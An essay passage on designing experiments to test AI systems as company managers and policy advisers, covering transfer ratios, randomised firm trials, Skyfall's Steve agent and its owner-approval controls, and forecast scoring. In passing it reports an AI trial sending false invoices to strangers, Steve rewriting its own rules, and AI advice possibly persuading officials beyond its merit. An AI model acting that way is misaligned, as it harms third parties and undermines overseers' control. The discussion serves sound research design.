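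Keeping management out of the training is difficult. Novels, court records and email archives are full of people persuading and commanding each other, so a model learns about both from ordinary text. Filtering out all of this text would leave a strange and probably weak model. The developer could instead remove management and persuasion only from the later training, including the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. This version of the experiment would show whether a developer trying to build a better programmer also gets a better manager. It wouldn't show whether reasoning alone can produce a leader, but that question matters less for safety.

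If Amodei is right, the ratio should rise as models grow and the checkable tasks become more varied. Sutskever's view implies that it will stay low. If the developer used a hundred times more computing power for training and the ratio rose from 0.2 to 0.6, that would count heavily against Sutskever's view. If the ratio stayed at 0.2, that would count against Amodei's. These thresholds are illustrative, but the developer should choose some before training starts.

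If the management test is too easy, the ratio can wrongly suggest that transfer has improved. Suppose a small model scores 20 before training, 40 after mathematics and code, and 60 after management training, which gives a ratio of 0.5. A larger model scores 50, 65 and 70, which gives a ratio of 0.75, even though its gain from mathematics and code is only 15 points, compared with 20 for the small model. The ratio rose only because the larger model was already close to the top of the test.

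Testing people on CEO-Bench, the software company simulator, would show how hard it is. It has no human results, but Skyfall tested people on its own amusement park simulator in late 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that the human players ran a park several times better than the leading language models did. Those models are now a year old, so the comparison is worth repeating with current models.

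A university could afford the experiment on small models like those Yin and colleagues trained. But small models may be too weak to run even a simulated company, and the dispute is partly about what happens as models grow. To test a leading model, researchers need a copy from before its final training, a record of its training data, and enough computing power to train it several times. The big developers have all of these and mostly sell access to finished models. Outsiders can train openly released models, but few of their makers publish the training data, so outsiders can't confirm which tasks the models have already been trained on.

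Running the experiment on a leading model would probably cost millions of dollars and take several months. A developer has little commercial reason to withhold useful data from a model or to announce that its programming assistant has become a skilled persuader. A developer that did run the experiment could let outside researchers choose the final tests and keep them secret until training ended.

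### Assigning companies at random

A high transfer ratio would still leave doubts about real companies. To address them, researchers could recruit willing owners and randomly assign their companies to three groups. An AI would manage the companies in the first group and advise the usual managers in the second, while the third group carried on as before. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured.

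People who expect skill to carry over would predict that companies with an AI manager grow faster than those left alone, and at least as fast as those with an AI adviser. Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests that companies with an AI adviser would do better, because their usual managers can add unwritten knowledge to the AI's analysis. The first view would lose support if AI managers did worse than the usual ones and newer models didn't narrow the gap, and the second if AI managers beat AI advisers in companies with staff.

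Economists already run trials like this. *Building High-Growth Firms Through Training the Owner vs Through Linking the Firm* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2018) is a registered plan to randomly assign firms with 2 to 15 workers to five groups. One group would get no help. The other four would each get one of the following: training for the owner, consulting, help with hiring a specialist, or a link to outside firms that do the specialist's work. An AI trial could similarly include a group of companies that get a new human manager. Without that group, if the AI did better than the usual owners, the reason might be that almost any new manager would have done better too.

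Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them got access to leading AI models, and a randomly chosen group also learned how other companies had reorganised around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. Since both groups had the same tools, the gain came from human managers learning where to use them, which an AI manager would have to work out for itself.

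The number of companies needed depends mostly on how much growth varies for other reasons. Researchers can measure growth as the natural logarithm of this year's revenue divided by last year's. Suppose its standard deviation, $\sigma$, is 0.5 and the AI's true effect, $\delta$, is 0.10, or about 10.5% more revenue. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the usual statistical standards, each group needs

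$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 392$$

companies. Both inputs are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Halving the effect quadruples the number of companies, and so does doubling the standard deviation.

| True effect on revenue | Companies per group if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Companies per group if $\sigma$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
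| 0.20 (about 22% more) | 98 | 392 |
| 0.10 (about 10.5% more) | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 (about 5% more) | 1,568 | 6,272 |

A standard deviation of 0.5 may be too low for the small companies most likely to volunteer. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996) found in *Scaling behavior in economics* that the spread of growth rates among listed American manufacturers was proportional to sales to the power of −0.2, so companies with a thousandth of the sales would have growth rates about four times as spread out.

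Researchers can reduce the number of companies they need by choosing similar ones. In an example from the World Bank's Development Impact blog, cutting a sample from 300 firms to the 270 most alike raises the chance of detecting an effect from 74% to 95%, though the result then applies only to firms of that kind. The blog also recommends measuring noisy outcomes such as profits several times. If a company's results in different months have a correlation of 0.3, averaging four months of results roughly halves the number of companies needed.

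Large companies can run quicker trials on their own customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes large randomised experiments at an online retailer, each comparing one AI-assisted process with the company's usual practice. Such trials work well for testing a search page or a customer service system, but not a merger, because a company can't carry one out for only half of its customers.

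The researchers should also decide in advance how to count failures. If an owner takes back control after two months, the company should stay in the AI group, or the worst AI-run companies would disappear from the results. A bankrupt company has no revenue, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers should compare survival separately.

Buying 392 companies for an AI to run, at up to $1 million each, could cost $392 million. Paying the owners of all 1,176 companies $20,000 each to take part would instead cost about $24 million, plus the fees for running the models. Recruitment and a full year of management would take about two years. That may be too short, since McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI in American factories reduced productivity and profits at first and brought gains only later.

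### Skyfall's three businesses

In July 2026 Skyfall announced a much smaller experiment, in which it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and try to double its revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would keep only legal duties such as signing documents and filing taxes. Earlier AI "chief executives" had much less power. The Chinese company NetDragon gave an AI called Tang Yu that title at a subsidiary in 2022, but PYMNTS reports that people still made the major decisions.

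By November Skyfall AI had bought three businesses, but its AI, a network of agents called Steve, had less authority than the company had announced in July. According to the November announcement, a human owner sets the direction and makes "business-critical decisions". Software checks each action Steve proposes against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 without approval. These limits are sensible, but they make it hard to tell how much of a good result is due to Steve.

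The results so far are mixed. The first business's monthly revenue grew to 2.3 times its earlier level in a quarter. The second's revenue had fallen for five years and has now stabilised, though Stanciuc reports that it is still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business. The third had been running on Steve for only a week. Skyfall supplied all of these figures. The first two businesses had been running on Steve for "over two months", so some of the first one's growth that quarter may predate Steve.

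Skyfall's announcement includes no profit figures and no revenue in dollars. A business that earns $200 a month can double its revenue with a few new customers. A company can also increase its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth.

Luck could produce a similar success. If growth, measured on a natural log scale, follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one company in 12 will double its revenue by chance. The chance that at least one of three companies will do so is about 23%. Skyfall plans to buy five more start-ups for $2 million, and with eight companies the chance would be about 50%. Growth over a single quarter would normally vary less, but extreme results are far more common than a bell curve suggests. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) report in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* that sales at listed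 American companies rise or fall by a factor of more than 150 in about one in 1,000 annual changes.

The experiment has no control group, so nobody knows what a human buyer would have achieved with the same businesses and budget. Skyfall could give half of its eight companies to human managers. But with four companies in each group and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log revenue, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if Steve's companies brought in about 2.7 times as much revenue as the human-run ones.

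Steve can attach a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level to each proposal, and it later compares the forecast with the result. If Skyfall published hundreds of these forecasts about prices, emails and advertising before the results came in, outsiders could check whether Steve understands the business. Skyfall also plans public dashboards that show each business's goals and decisions under an anonymous name. The dashboards would be more useful if an independent auditor could see the real accounts.

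The founders have a strong interest in a good result. One of them, Sam Pasupalak, puts the opportunity "in the trillions", according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). However, they have promised to publish failures and have already described one. During a website update, two agents kept handing the job back to each other, and one lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. If that account is accurate, Steve corrected a management problem, whereas Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, forgot its own attendance policy for months.

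UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) objects that a chief executive's main job is to get people to understand a decision and act on it. A company worth less than $1 million has few people to convince. The objection is stronger because Skyfall planned to offer any staff a "generous departure package", which would leave the AI with nobody to lead. According to BetaKit, Pasupalak himself accepts that the technology can't replicate the skill of managing human relationships.

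This is a good reason not to treat success at Skyfall as proof that AI could run a large company, but choosing prices and products is part of a chief executive's job too. Even a business without employees matters for judging catastrophic risk, because an AI could use one to earn money without winning anyone's loyalty.

### Scoring policy advice against events

A government could compare AI advice with human advice on decisions it has to make anyway, such as whether to extend a bus subsidy. The test would work like this:

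1. A team of officials and an AI receive the same documents and write advice of the same length and format. The officials can use search engines and spreadsheets but no language model.
2. Both give probabilities for what will happen under each option, such as a 70% chance that bus journeys rise by at least 5% within a year.
3. An independent body stores the forecasts, and an editor removes clues about who wrote each piece of advice.
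4. Senior officials rate the advice without knowing which is which, and make their decision.
5. When the results are known, the independent body calculates each side's Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the AI to do about as well as the officials. People who think there is much room to improve on human judgement would expect the AI to win clearly, and by more as models improve. Suppose, again for illustration, that the difference between the AI's and the officials' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and that the AI's true advantage is 0.02. Detecting that advantage would take about $7.84 \times 0.15^2 / 0.02^2 = 441$ independent questions. A clear AI win on that many questions would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, while a tie that persisted through several generations of models would count against their critics.

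If each piece of advice takes one official a week, 441 pieces would take nearly ten years of work and might cost about $1 million. A large government could spread the work over many departments. The results would take at least a year, and much longer for subjects such as schools or pensions.

The independent body can score only the forecasts for the option the government chose. Randomised policy trials would partly solve this. For example, before half of a country's towns send reminder letters to taxpayers, the AI and the officials could each predict the results for both halves. A year later, the researchers could check whether each correctly predicted the difference the letters made. This works for policies that a government can try in some places and not others, but not for a treaty or a war.

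Forecasts also don't show whether the advice included the best option. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, for example, the AI models never made a concession. Before reading any advice, an independent panel could list the options it expects a good adviser to mention, then check how many each side left out.

The senior officials' ratings would be useful even if they were wrong. If the officials preferred the AI's advice even though its forecasts were no better, the advice would be more convincing than its quality justified. Governments would then have reason to be cautious, and developers would have reason not to train AI systems to maximize officials' approval.

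### Employees and officials who didn't volunteer

An employee who depends on their wages can't easily refuse an AI manager, even if the company's owner has agreed to one. Researchers should therefore let staff move to a human manager without losing pay, leave dismissals to people, and guarantee wages if the AI runs out of money. Customers and suppliers need some protection too, since strangers received false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs trial.

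These safeguards make the experiment less realistic. If a person approves every large purchase, the trial measures the AI and its supervisor together, and the supervisor may prevent mistakes that would have bankrupted the company. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording each decision the supervisor blocks and asking independent managers whether the AI's choice was reasonable, though they still won't know what would have happened.

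Experiments on persuading officials raise a more serious problem, because researchers who had an AI secretly lobby real ministers would be interfering with decisions that affect millions of people who never agreed to take part. If the officials knew about the experiment, they would be more careful than usual, so the result would probably understate the danger. Researchers could instead use retired officials and invented decisions, or let serving officials choose between options that the government already considers equally good. Both designs would be safer, but they wouldn't show how officials behave when their careers depend on the choice.

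### Better models before the results arrive

By the end of the business trial, its AI managers would be far behind the leading models. If the length of software tasks that leading models can finish kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year trial. If the AI managers failed, optimists could therefore dismiss the result because the models tested were no longer in use.

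If AI managers beat human ones, later models would probably do so too, though newer models haven't always earned more in Vending-Bench. A loss would be much weaker evidence about how the next generation would perform.

Researchers could keep the AI managers current by upgrading them during the trial, and they would learn more by choosing at random which companies get each upgrade first. If half of the AI-run companies got a new model in March and the rest in September, the difference between the two groups in summer would show whether a better model makes a better manager. If several upgrades improved scores on mathematics and code but not company results, that would be good evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to management. Each group would include only half of the AI-run companies, however, so researchers would need a larger trial to detect small improvements.

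Simulators could also give quicker answers if researchers first checked them against real-world trials. The researchers would run at least several models in both, and see whether the models that do well in the simulator also do well in the trial. If they do, developers could test a new model in the simulator within days and have some reason to trust the result. A developer's scores would be useless for this purpose if it trained its models on the simulator.

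Some evidence could arrive before any of the large experiments finish.

| Early sign | Whose view it should weaken | When it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer ratio on unfamiliar simulated companies rises steadily with model size | Sutskever and others who think models generalise badly | Within months, if a developer runs the test |
| The ratio stays low as models grow, although the management test leaves plenty of room to improve | Amodei and others who expect broad transfer | Within months, if a developer runs the test |
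| Developers still buy separate practice environments for each new office skill | People who expect training on varied tasks to produce general skill | Over the next year or two |
| An AI trained in one simulated company beats experienced managers in another with different rules | People who think practice stays narrow | Within about a year |
| AI managers keep their staff and outperform human managers of similar companies for a year, with audited accounts | People who think unwritten knowledge and leadership will hold AI back | In about two years |
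| AI managers need rescuing as often after several model upgrades as before | People who expect better models to become good managers | In one to two years |
| AI clearly beats trained teams with simple tools at predicting the results of policy trials | Narayanan and Kapoor, on headroom in judgement | In one to two years |
| AI only ties with those teams through several more generations of models | People who expect superhuman judgement soon | In two to three years |
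| Strategies that an AI proposed and most experts rejected succeed more often than the experts' own choices | Felin, who thinks AI cannot do strategy | After several years |
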